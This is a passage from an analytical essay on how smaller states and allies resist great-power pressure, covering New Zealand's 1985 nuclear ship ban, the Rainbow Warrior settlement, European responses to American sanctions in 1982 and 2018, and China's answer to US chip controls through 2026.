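India still could not buy reactors or uranium freely, because the 1978 Act and the suppliers' rules remained. In July 2005 Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India. Under the plan that followed, India would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection. It would keep its weapons and stay outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

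The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so a single member could have blocked the plan. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that held out for conditions before the group exempted India in September 2008. Bush signed the American agreement into law on 8 October. In The Diplomat's *Looking Back*, Raymond Vickery, a former American trade official, credits the same alliance of business and Indian-American groups that had worked against the 1998 sanctions, and also mentions a shared concern about China. Washington was willing to change the rules for India because it had become a more valuable partner than it was in 1974.

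By then India had spent 34 years largely shut out of nuclear trade. It had built its own reactors in that time, but it mined too little uranium for them, and by 2008 many were running well below capacity. The exemption lifted the restriction on trade, but India still needed uranium from abroad. Under the American law that made the agreement possible, cooperation would stop if India tested another nuclear device.

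## New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships, 1984 to 2016

In the mid-1980s, New Zealand's Labour government defied the United States by refusing to admit American warships unless it knew they carried no nuclear weapons. The country had about 3.5 million people, four frigates and no nuclear weapons of its own. Unlike Tito's Yugoslavia, it had no rival great power to support it. The United States responded by ending most military cooperation and suspending its promise to defend New Zealand, but it did not restrict trade. In the same years, New Zealand gave way to France, which could obstruct its butter sales in Europe, and handed over two imprisoned French agents.

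### The refusal of the USS Buchanan

Australia, New Zealand and the United States signed the ANZUS security treaty in 1951. In Article IV, each recognised that an armed attack on any of them in the Pacific would endanger its own safety, and each promised to act to meet the danger.

Labour won New Zealand's election in July 1984 with a manifesto that promised both to keep nuclear weapons out and to stay in ANZUS. The ban had wide support. According to the CIA's *Growth and Manipulation of Antinuclear Sentiment in East Asia* (1986), three of the four parties in the election had anti-nuclear platforms and together won 60 percent of the vote.

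The two promises were hard to reconcile because the United States would "neither confirm nor deny" that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, though it readily said which ships had nuclear reactors. James Morton, then political counsellor at the American embassy in Wellington, explained the secrecy about weapons in an oral history published by ADST, which interviews retired American diplomats. If Washington identified an unarmed ship, the Soviet Union would know that the ship could not use nuclear weapons until it had gone somewhere to load them. A country that insisted on a declaration therefore shut out practically the whole US Navy. More than 40 percent of American combat ships had reactors, the NZ Herald reports, and almost all could carry nuclear weapons.

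Officials spent the second half of 1984 looking for a compromise. Washington first asked for general permission for port calls throughout 1985, but New Zealand asked it to propose a specific visit. The State Department then suggested one ship at the time of a naval exercise in March, according to a Reuters report in the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* files. Gerald Hensley, head of the Prime Minister's Department under the new prime minister, David Lange, said in the NZ Herald that New Zealand itself had nominated the destroyer USS Buchanan. The ship ran on conventional fuel and probably carried no nuclear weapons, and Hensley hoped a visit would settle the matter for three or four years.

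But Lange's deputy prime minister had not known about the talks, and Labour MPs objected. The government refused the Buchanan entry on 4 February 1985 because the United States would not say whether the ship was nuclear-capable, as NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand* recounts. Lange's popularity surged after the refusal.

### What the United States withdrew

On 21 February Secretary of State George Shultz sent President Reagan a list of measures, a document now in the Reagan Library. The United States had already cancelled the March exercise, four smaller exercises or meetings, and a visit by its army chief. It would also leave New Zealand out of other exercises in 1985 and postpone that year's meeting of the ANZUS Council, where the three countries' ministers met. New Zealanders already on American training courses could finish them, but the Pentagon planned to withdraw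 invitations to courses that had not begun. Officers on exchange would complete their tours, and nobody would replace them.

Access to officials also shrank. The Pentagon's proposed guidelines postponed all official visits indefinitely. They limited unscheduled talks to personnel below the rank of general or admiral, except for New Zealand's defence attaché. Preferably, these talks would cover only matters affecting the safety or continued operation of New Zealand's forces.

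Jon Glassman, the State Department's country director for Australia and New Zealand, recalled reading the sanctions to Lange at a secret meeting in Los Angeles. They included a complete end to intelligence sharing. Lange replied that without intelligence reports he would have more time to read the comics in parliament. A New Zealand official who had worked on the intelligence exchange began sobbing when Americans told him. Glassman may be wrong that the cut was complete, since Time's *Diplomacy: A Rise in the Temperature* listed only "some intelligence sharing" among the losses.

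In October Reagan decided to keep the measures. His directive, the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* (1985), also ended New Zealand's privileges as a very close ally in buying American weapons. New Zealand could still buy them on the terms given to other friendly countries.

These losses fell mainly on soldiers, sailors and intelligence officers. Most voters would hardly have noticed them.

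### Why Washington left trade alone

Trade sanctions would have hurt many more New Zealanders. The Los Angeles Times' *Lange Says U.S. Cuts Back New Zealand Military Ties* reported that the United States was New Zealand's third-largest trading partner and that Lange admitted his country would be "at risk" from economic sanctions.

The White House's *United States Policy toward the New Zealand Government* (1985) told departments not to impose economic sanctions or appear to be imposing them, though New Zealand could no longer expect special economic favours. In his memorandum, Shultz favoured restraint because he thought a petulant response would make it harder for this New Zealand government or the next to change its mind, and would let Lange portray the United States as a bully. It could also upset the "far more important relationship with Australia" and cause a backlash in other countries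 that cooperated with Washington.

Some officials wanted to go further. In December 1985 one of them told Reuters that economic cooperation was at stake too, according to Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. A year later John Lehman, the US navy secretary, called for removing New Zealand's trade benefits. *Trade penalty not planned by U.S*, from the New Zealand news agency PA, reports that the American ambassador promptly said there were no plans for trade sanctions.

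New Zealand's freedom to refuse therefore depended partly on American restraint, and in Pettit's terms that dependence left it exposed to domination. But the restraint was partly self-interested, because Shultz expected sanctions to damage American interests elsewhere.

### The allies Washington was worried about

The United States did not need New Zealand's ports. Pentagon officials told Morton before he left for Wellington that the navy sent a ship or two each year just for the sake of the alliance. They worried about what they called the New Zealand disease, the danger that Norway, Denmark or others would start choosing which alliance duties to accept. Glassman remembered the sanctions as a lesson for Europe and Japan.

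Shultz had the same purpose. He told Reagan that the measures by themselves were unlikely to change New Zealand's policy, but would send a signal to countries where military cooperation mattered more.

The CIA considered Australia the most important of these countries in the region. If Australia closed its ports, its bases and the intelligence and communications facilities it shared with the United States, American forces would lose much of their ability to operate in the South Pacific and the Indian Ocean. In a December 1985 survey, only 27 percent of Australians supported the United States over New Zealand in the dispute. The agency expected Australia's Labor leaders to keep the ports open for a year or two but was less confident about the years after that, because most voters under 30 were anti-nuclear.

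Australia's leaders had strong reasons to stay close to Washington. Hensley's 2013 book, *Friendly Fire*, cites the memoirs of Bill Hayden, Australia's foreign minister, who wrote that some senior politicians expected to lose office after one term if Australia left ANZUS. Glassman recalled that the Australians pressed Washington hard to act against New Zealand because they feared its policy would spread through their own party.

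The CIA saw less danger elsewhere. Japan's Communists and Socialists urged Tokyo to copy New Zealand's ban, but the government replied that its security treaty required it to admit American ships. A few small Pacific states seemed more likely to follow New Zealand, and Vanuatu already banned nuclear ships. The Philippines, home to the largest American bases in the region, seemed unlikely to follow.

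Australia continued to admit American warships, and welcomed the Buchanan itself in March 1985. The punishment of New Zealand may have helped to keep Australia and Japan cooperating with the United States, but both governments already wanted American protection and would probably have cooperated anyway.

### The end of the guarantee

Lange introduced a bill in December 1985 to make the ban law. The State Department had said that passing it would almost certainly end New Zealand's place in ANZUS, but the United States acted before the vote. In August 1986, after meeting Hayden in San Francisco, Shultz suspended American security obligations to New Zealand "pending adequate corrective measures". He said that New Zealand had a right to its choice and that the two countries were parting as friends, according to NZPA's *U.S. suspends treaty tie*. Australia backed the suspension but kept its own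 defence ties with New Zealand.

New Zealanders may have overestimated what the guarantee was worth. In 1983, according to Australian cabinet papers described in the NZ Herald, Shultz privately told the other ANZUS ministers about the limits on American military support. Robert Muldoon, Lange's conservative predecessor, wanted to keep those limits from the public because he feared that support for the alliance would fall. A poll in March 1985, after the first cuts, found that 69 percent of New Zealanders still expected the United States to help if someone attacked their country.

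Unlike West Germany, New Zealand had no hostile power nearby, so it could lose the guarantee without spending heavily to replace it.

The *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* took effect on 8 June 1987 (New Zealand Legislation, 1987). Section 9 requires the prime minister to consider all relevant information and advice before admitting a foreign warship (NZLII, 1987). The prime minister must be satisfied that the ship carries no nuclear explosive device, according to the foreign ministry's guidance, *Request of Diplomatic Clearance for Foreign Military State Aircraft and Vessel* (MFAT). Section 10 applies the same test to military aircraft seeking to land, and section 11 bans nuclear-powered ships outright.

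Under these rules a visiting navy does not have to declare anything, because the prime minister makes the judgment. That did not satisfy the United States in 1987, because each approval would have made public New Zealand's belief that a particular American ship carried no nuclear weapons.

### Butter and the Rainbow Warrior

On 10 July 1985, five months after New Zealand refused the Buchanan, two bombs sank the Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour. The environmental group Greenpeace was about to use the ship to protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Fernando Pereira, a Dutch citizen, drowned. Two days later, New Zealand police questioned two French secret service officers, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur. In September, France's prime minister admitted that French agents had sunk the ship under orders. In November, Mafart and Prieur pleaded guilty to manslaughter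 and to damaging the ship, and a court sentenced each to ten years in prison. These facts appear in the United Nations' *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990), the award from a later arbitration.

France wanted its officers back and could use trade to apply pressure. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, set how much butter New Zealand could sell to Britain, and France, as a member, could oppose the next allocation. New Zealand said that France had brought trade into the dispute through actions it had taken or threatened. France denied this but was willing to make promises about trade as part of a settlement.

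New Zealand could not take France to the International Court of Justice without France's consent, because in 1974 France had withdrawn its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Zealand and France settle Greenpeace dispute* reported that direct talks broke down over the prisoners. In June 1986, after an appeal by the Dutch prime minister, both governments asked the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, for a ruling and agreed to accept it as binding.

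He issued it on 6 July. PA's *Full text of ruling by Secretary-General* (1986) gives the terms:

| Issue | What each side wanted | The ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | New Zealand wanted one, and France was willing | A formal and unqualified apology from France's prime minister |
| Compensation | New Zealand asked for at least $9 million, and France offered at most $4 million | $7 million |
| The two officers | New Zealand wanted them kept in custody, and France wanted them home at once | Three years at a French base on Hao, an atoll in French Polynesia |
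| Trade | New Zealand wanted promises, and France was willing to give some | France would not oppose butter sales to Britain of up to 77,000 tonnes in 1987 and 75,000 in 1988, nor obstruct an agreement on lamb and mutton |
| Later disputes | New Zealand wanted binding arbitration, and France did not object | A tribunal of three |

The two officers could not talk to the press, and they could leave the island only with the consent of both governments. France had to report on them every three months.

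New Zealand got more than half of the disputed money and two years' protection for its butter. In return, it gave up control of prisoners who had served eight months of ten-year sentences. Lange considered the settlement a win when the prisoners reached Hao in July. But The Press' *Mafart and Prieur reach Hao at start of three-year stay* (1986) also reports his view that the affair had taught New Zealand "the impotence of small countries" in conflicts with large powers without an established forum for arbitration.

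Lange had joked about losing American intelligence, but he could not take a threat to butter exports as lightly. If Britain had cut its purchases, farmers would have lost income within a season, and New Zealand had no comparable buyer ready to replace Britain. No one can know whether Lange would also have compromised with the United States if it had threatened New Zealand's exports.

France paid the money but did not keep the officers on Hao for three years. It flew Mafart home in December 1987 for emergency hospital treatment and never sent him back, as Quimbee's *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)* recounts. Prieur, who was pregnant, followed in May 1988. That September, New Zealand used the arbitration clause to ask the tribunal to order both officers back. In April 1990 the tribunal found that France had broken the agreement in both cases, but it did not order their return because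 the three years had run out. It recommended instead that France put $2 million into a fund to promote friendly relations between the two countries. New Zealand had used the clause to win a public judgment against a much stronger state, but too late to enforce the officers' confinement.

### American warships return

In 1991 the United States announced that it would remove nuclear weapons from all its naval vessels except strategic submarines. Most of its conventionally powered ships could then meet New Zealand's test. New Zealand's National Party, which had opposed the ban in 1986, was now in government and ordered a review of section 11, according to Wills and Sinton (1991), in *New Zealand*. An American official then stationed in Hawaii recalled that a New Zealand study found detectable radioactivity in the harbours but traced it to hospital waste. Section 11's ban on nuclear-powered ships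 nevertheless remained in place.

The US Navy stayed away for another 25 years. In the early 1990s the American military still barred New Zealand's forces from its Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.

Relations with the United States improved after New Zealand sent troops to Afghanistan. In 2010 the two governments signed the Wellington Declaration, which renewed their cooperation, and in 2012 the United States let New Zealand warships visit American bases again. ADST probably overstates the recovery when it describes the ANZUS alliance as fully restored, since Cronic concludes in *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* that the nuclear dispute was never fully resolved.

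In 2016 Prime Minister John Key approved a visit by the destroyer USS Sampson, the first American warship to dock in New Zealand since the 1980s. New Zealand got the visit without repealing its ban on nuclear ships. Its officials still assess the nuclear capabilities of every visiting warship, according to MFAT's *Diplomatic Clearances For Aircraft and Vessels* (2026).

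## European allies against American sanctions, 1982 and 2018

New Zealand's government could turn away American ships because it controlled its own ports. Resisting is harder for a government when a stronger state pressures its companies instead. In 1982 the United States told European manufacturers not to supply a Soviet gas pipeline, and in 2018 it told European companies to stop doing business with Iran. European governments objected both times. In 1982 the manufacturers began delivering, and Washington dropped its sanctions within five months. In 2018 most of the large companies left Iran within months, although European law forbade them to obey the American sanctions.

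### Turbines for a Soviet pipeline

The pipeline would carry gas about 4,650 kilometres from Siberia to the Soviet Union's western border, for sale to West Germany, France, Italy and others. Gas loses pressure as it flows, so the line needed 41 compressor stations, where turbines would drive the compressors. According to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), AEG-Kanis of West Germany, Nuovo Pignone of Italy and John Brown of Scotland had contracts for 125 turbines of a General Electric design. General Electric would supply most of the rotors, the spinning core of each turbine. Only one European company, Alsthom-Atlantique of France, had a licence to make those rotors, and the Soviet Union had ordered 40 from it.

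In December 1981 Poland's Communist government imposed martial law. President Reagan held Moscow responsible and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which stopped General Electric from exporting $175 million of rotors and other parts. Apart from Poland, his officials disliked the pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe, because they thought it would earn Moscow billions of dollars a year and make NATO allies dependent on Soviet gas. The allies expected the gas to cover only about 3 percent of Western Europe's energy needs, and they wanted the factory orders at a time when unemployment was near its highest since the 1930s.

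The ban had a gap because some rotors had already reached Europe and Alsthom could make more. On 18 June 1982 Reagan closed it by extending the sanctions to equipment produced by American companies' foreign subsidiaries or by foreign companies under American licences (Reagan Library, 1982). The State Department had opposed this step in February, while it was still asking the allies to adopt similar measures (CIA, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*, 1982).

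### The legal claim

Under the new rules, a company in Europe needed American permission to re-export American-made machinery to the Soviet Union. A company that Americans owned or controlled needed permission even for equipment with nothing American in it. The rules also covered products a company made using American technical data, if it paid royalties for the data or had promised in its licence to follow American export rules. The rules applied even to contracts that companies had already signed.

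The European Community (1982) called the rules unlawful. It argued that a state may normally regulate conduct on its own territory and by its own nationals, and that a company founded and based in Europe was neither on American territory nor an American national. It also argued that a promise in a private licence could not give the United States a power that international law denied it. The Community added that American law discouraged American companies from joining other countries' boycotts, so the United States was demanding something it would not accept from others.

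### Orders to deliver

In August 1982, CIA analysts thought most of the companies would probably obey Washington if their own governments did not intervene. John Brown stood to lose about $250 million if it broke its contract, enough to bankrupt its turbine business and put 1,700 people out of work. But it relied entirely on General Electric parts, so an American blacklisting could also bankrupt it.

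On 2 August 1982 the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used a 1980 law to forbid four companies, including John Brown, to comply with the American embargo. He also complained in Parliament that the United States was still shipping grain to the Soviet Union while expecting its allies to bear the brunt of sanctions (Hansard, 1982).

The French government went further by requisitioning the services of Dresser France under a 1959 law meant for national needs, after the firm's parent company in Dallas told it to stop work on 21 compressors for the pipeline. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) gives a chronology of the deliveries and penalties that followed.

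| Company | First shipment in 1982 | Its government's position | American goods and technology it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France and Creusot-Loire | Three compressors, August | France ordered delivery | All |
| Nuovo Pignone | Two compressors, by early September | Italy said it would honour contracts | Oil and gas only |
| John Brown | Six turbines, September | Britain ordered delivery | Oil and gas only |
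| AEG-Kanis | Two turbines, by early October | West Germany approved but said it could not order delivery | Oil and gas only |

The penalties became milder after the first shipment because Reagan's own cabinet wanted them to. NZPA-Reuter's *Soft line on U.K. firm urged* reported that Secretary of State Shultz and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige telephoned Reagan on his holiday to ask for a lighter penalty for John Brown.

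### Why Reagan lifted the sanctions

The National Security Council (1982) discussed the sanctions on 9 November. Baldrige said they were as effective as they would ever be, because companies and countries would find ways round them within a couple of years. Shultz expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline regardless, and did not want the sanctions still in place when it was completed, since that would look like failure. American exporters were also losing business. Baldrige warned that Alsthom would take over General Electric's rotor sales if the ban continued.

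Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wanted to maintain some of the pressure. He noted that in four months Alsthom had shown no sign of replacing General Electric, and that most observers thought it would need at least two years to do so.

Reagan announced on 13 November that he was lifting the sanctions because the allies had agreed on a common policy. According to the White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), the allies would tighten controls on high technology, coordinate their export credits and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. Weinberger had said that, apart from the pause in gas contracts, this was an agreement to consider an agreement. French officials denied having agreed to anything, according to Papers Past, and President Mitterrand said that good sense had won. The agreement looks mainly like a dignified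 way to end the sanctions, though they had done the Soviets some harm. The CIA expected the sanctions to delay the pipeline's near-full operation by about a year.

The Europeans got the measure lifted, but John Brown still needed General Electric's parts. Washington also kept its claim that American law could apply to companies abroad. During the talks the Europeans had proposed a joint study of that question, but an American negotiator refused to include it in the agreement.

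### Leaving Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the EU, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and announced that American sanctions would return. These included secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with a target country even when no American takes part. A European company that stayed in Iran risked fines, exclusion from the American market and loss of access to dollars.

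The French oil company Total signed a contract in 2017 to develop an Iranian gas field. In *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* (2018), published eight days after Trump announced the withdrawal, Total said it would leave the project unless Washington granted it a waiver. It reported that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, Americans held more than 30 percent of its shares, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States, while it had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Total never got the waiver, despite support from the French and European authorities, according to DW's *French energy giant Total officially pulls out of Iran*.

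By the end of September, Siemens, Volkswagen, Renault, Airbus, Air France, Maersk and Allianz had also stopped or cut back their Iranian business. *European performance*, a study by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, estimates that European companies gave up at least €38 billion in deals, investment and revenue. French companies accounted for €33 billion of that.

### A law against obeying

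The EU already had a blocking statute, adopted in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. In August 2018 it added the restored Iran sanctions to the list of foreign laws that the statute covers. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the listed laws and denies effect in the EU to foreign court rulings based on them. Anyone the sanctions harm can sue for damages. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* describes these rules and how companies used them up to March 2021.

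The penalties for breaking the statute were far too small to outweigh the American ones. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2018) advised that most member states set maximum fines well under $1 million, while American fines could reach billions.

Companies also had legal ways around the EU's blocking statute. According to *Cos. Caught Between Iran Sanctions and EU Blocking Statute*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, a company could still leave Iran on the basis of its own economic assessment. A company afraid of losing its American bank could describe that fear as an economic assessment. In October 2018 a Hamburg court used much the same reasoning to let a bank drop a customer, although an Italian court ordered another bank to keep serving a company with Iranian partners. The Commission could also license a company to obey the American rules if disobeying would seriously damage it, and gave the financial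 company Clearstream such a licence in 2020.

### SWIFT and INSTEX

SWIFT, based in Belgium, runs the network that banks worldwide use to send one another payment instructions. A bank without access struggles to move money abroad. SWIFT had restored Iranian banks' access only in 2016, after a four-year break. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reported that Washington had warned SWIFT it could face sanctions itself, while the EU had tried to use the blocking statute to stop it from complying. On 5 November 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks. It did not mention the American threat and said it was acting for the stability of the global financial system.

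Britain, France and Germany then tried to enable trade with Iran without cross-border bank payments. In January 2019 they founded a company called INSTEX (Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges). Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and a French company buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farm. With INSTEX and an Iranian partner keeping the accounts, the French buyer could pay the German seller in euros and the hospital could pay the farm in rials, so no money would move between Europe and Iran.

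This works only if trade is roughly balanced. Europe's purchases of Iranian oil had partly funded its exports to Iran, but they ended in May 2019 when Washington cancelled its last exemptions. European companies then had far more to sell to Iran than to buy from it, so INSTEX needed a large stock of euros to pay exporters. Its first line of credit was only several million euros, according to Iran Watch's *Why Companies around the World are Reversing Course on Iran Business*.

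INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of medicine for blood disorders in March 2020. American sanctions generally allowed trade in medicine, so even this sale barely challenged them. INSTEX's shareholders, by then ten European governments, voted to dissolve it on 9 March 2023.

Each side blamed the other for INSTEX's failure. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), the three founding governments accused Iran of blocking every later proposal for political reasons. An Iranian spokesman quoted in the Financial Tribune replied that the Europeans had never given INSTEX proper funding or long-term credit. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, by a co-author of the first public proposal for such a company, mostly blames Europe. Junior diplomats ran INSTEX at first, and when they asked finance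 ministries and central banks for help, many officials did not want to weaken American sanctions. The timing supports this view. Iran's refusals may explain why there was no second sale, but even before the first, INSTEX had lost the oil trade that might have made it useful.

### Why governments that won in 1982 failed in 2018

The most likely explanation is that the governments needed different things from their companies in 1982 and 2018. In 1982 they needed only a few deliveries. John Brown already had six rotors, and a minister could order it to ship six turbines. Trade with Iran in 2018 depended on investors, shippers, insurers and banks continuing to work month after month. Each had its own American business to protect, and a refusal by any one of them could stop a sale. At Suez, Washington had pressured the British government through its currency, but in 2018 it could threaten European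 companies directly.

Iran mattered less to many European companies in 2018 than the pipeline had in 1982. Total said that leaving Iran would not affect its growth target, whereas Nuovo Pignone's pipeline contract was worth up to a year and a half of its sales. But low stakes cannot explain what happened to companies that wanted to stay. Of the 63 complaints that the Commission received about American sanctions on Iran and Cuba, 18 concerned banking problems such as blocked payments and closed accounts. One French company that had sold goods to Iran could not get its bank to pass on the money. And the stakes were high for governments, which regarded the nuclear agreement as a matter of national security.

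American restraint is a stronger rival explanation for Europe's success in 1982. Reagan's government softened its penalties within days and never threatened to shut John Brown or AEG out of the dollar system. American exporters were also pressing it to end the sanctions. In 2018 American companies had little business in Iran to lose, since their own government had long barred most of it. Europe's success in 1982 therefore doesn't prove that its companies could have survived the penalties that Total feared.

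The Europeans may also have been less willing to retaliate in 2018 than in 1982. In 1982 the Community's incoming ambassador to Washington compiled a list of possible retaliatory measures, including duties on American farm exports. Clingendael judges that in 2018 only retaliation amounting to full-scale economic war could have stopped companies from leaving Iran, and no European government wanted that.

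China is a partial test of whether state control over companies helps a country resist sanctions, because its government has more of that control than European governments do. It kept buying some Iranian oil, disguising part of it by routing it through Malaysia. Official figures still show its trade with Iran falling from $3–3.5 billion in June and July 2018 to $2 billion in the same months of 2019. The true fall was probably smaller, since disguised oil would not appear in those figures. State control seems to have helped China keep some of its trade with Iran, but not all of it.

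Exposure to American finance best explains why European companies left so fast. But some of the contrast with 1982 comes from Washington's decision that year to hold back.

### More law and less room

European governments had stronger legal powers in 2018 than in 1982. In 1982, West Germany said it had no power to tell AEG what to do, whereas in 2018 the blocking statute bound every company in the EU. Europe still had the right to trade with Iran, but its governments could do less with that right because the companies they relied on had too much to lose in the United States. A state's room to resist can shrink in this way without anyone deciding to give it up.

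It is less clear when European allies' room to resist American sanctions shrank. European companies may have become more dependent on American banks and investors between 1982 and 2018, but two cases from different industries are not enough to tell by how much. The United States may instead have begun to use a power it already had.

Cuba is an example of the second possibility. A 1996 American law lets Americans sue foreign companies that profit from property Cuba confiscated. Washington suspended that right to sue for 23 years, and European companies invested in Cuba during the suspension. In May 2019 Trump's government ended it, and European companies began receiving notices that they would be sued in American courts. The suspension had given them what Pettit calls latitude, but only for as long as Washington chose to maintain it.

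## China's response to American chip controls and tariffs, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, an American order shut down one of China's largest technology companies in under four weeks. China's leaders have since spent heavily on a domestic chip industry. In 2025 they also used China's hold on rare-earth metals to make the United States suspend some of its measures against China. By late 2026 Chinese companies were designing AI chips and training strong models, but they could not make enough chips, so some rented American chips abroad.

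### The order that stopped ZTE

ZTE, a Shenzhen-based maker of smartphones and telephone network equipment, had illegally supplied American technology to Iran and shipped equipment to North Korea. In March 2017 it settled with the US government, which suspended a seven-year ban on its access to American exports. ZTE said it would discipline the employees responsible but paid them bonuses instead. The Commerce Department activated the ban on 15 April 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

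American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm's chips, according to an article on the legal website JD Supra. ZTE could not sell a phone without its main chip, no matter how many of the other parts came from China. On 9 May it announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Chan 2018, *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban*).

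ZTE reopened in July on American terms. It paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its entire board. It also had to accept ten years of oversight by monitors chosen by the Commerce Department, which can reimpose the ban during that time if ZTE breaks the rules again. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in an interview quoted in Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). ZTE had broken American law, so this power was not wholly arbitrary, but the ban had shown that a foreign government could close a major Chinese employer.

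*China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the ZTE affair led China's leaders to treat chips as a matter of national security rather than economics. They came to expect harsher American measures and began removing American technology from their supply chain years before the United States imposed the harshest ones.

### From Huawei to the controls of October 2022

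Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or access may go to foreigners. In 2019 the United States put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecom equipment, on a list of companies whose suppliers need such licences. Huawei designed many of its own chips and paid foreign factories, mainly Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced a rule in May 2020 to stop this. The law firm Paul Hastings explained that the rule covered chips made to Huawei's designs on American equipment, even in factories outside the United States. Advanced chip factories everywhere use some American machines, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

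European governments had defied a similar American claim over pipeline turbines in 1982. But Taiwan depends on the United States for protection against China, so it had a strong reason not to help Huawei.

On 7 October 2022 President Joe Biden's administration extended the controls from particular companies to China as a whole. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the new rules barred Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers, from selling China their high-end AI chips. To stop China making its own, the administration also restricted chip design software, manufacturing equipment and the components of that equipment. An article in Time described American technology in these areas as nearly irreplaceable, but warned that the controls would need support from other countries. Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions on equipment in 2023.

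The Dutch mattered because their company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. China had been unable to buy them since Trump's first term. Without them, SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, has been stuck for years at the 7-nanometre generation of chips, which TSMC reached in 2018. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* says Chinese chipmakers might otherwise be at or near parity with the world's best.

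SMIC still achieved more than many American officials had expected. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made using older lithography machines.

### Rare earths

In 2017 China bought $130 billion of American goods and sold the United States $506 billion, so in a tariff war it would run out of imports to tax long before the United States did. It could do more damage by withholding exports that American factories needed.

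In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent within days, and China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125 percent. On 4 April China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets containing them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot. Carmakers use such magnets in electric motors, power steering and many small parts, and arms makers use them in missiles and aircraft. Other countries have rare-earth ores, but the metals are so chemically alike that separating them takes many steps. China does about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth refining and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets.

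Factories began to stop production within about two months. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of a small car in Japan later that month. In early June, European parts makers said several of their production lines had shut down. A magnet may account for very little of a car's cost, but a carmaker without it cannot finish the car, just as ZTE could not finish its phones.

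In May the two governments agreed to cut most of the new tariffs, but magnets remained scarce. Washington then restricted exports to China of chip design software and other goods. It lifted the software restriction in July, after China promised to speed up export licences for magnets. The same month it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened AI chip for the Chinese market that it had blocked in April. American officials had long said that export controls were not open to bargaining, but China had now obtained the release of controlled goods by restricting its own exports.

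### The truce and its extension

In late September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists, which added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China widened its own controls to more rare earths, lithium battery technology and certain industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as Washington had claimed authority over foreign chips made on American machines. Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff, but he and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce.

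| | What the United States did | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Halved a 20 percent tariff over fentanyl and kept a 24 percent tariff suspended | Kept a 24 percent tariff suspended but a 10 percent one in force |
| Export controls | Suspended the rule on subsidiaries | Suspended the October controls and measures against some American companies |
| Shipping | Suspended measures against China's maritime industry | Suspended port fees on American-linked ships |
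| Farm goods | – | Promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year |

China kept its April 2025 licensing rules, so it could still slow rare-earth deliveries without breaking the truce. In November 2026, AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* reported that shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated.

The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in September that both sides would extend it to 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China confirmed its part on 9 November. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) noted that the commerce ministry gave no further details. Washington also extended its suspensions, including the one on subsidiaries, Ma (2026) reported in *China extends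 pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* for the state-run Global Times.

By then American courts had struck down some of the tariffs Trump was trading away. The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) reported that Washington planned to replace those tariffs under another law, and that China had reserved the right to respond. The two governments had also proposed tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods but had not finished negotiating them.

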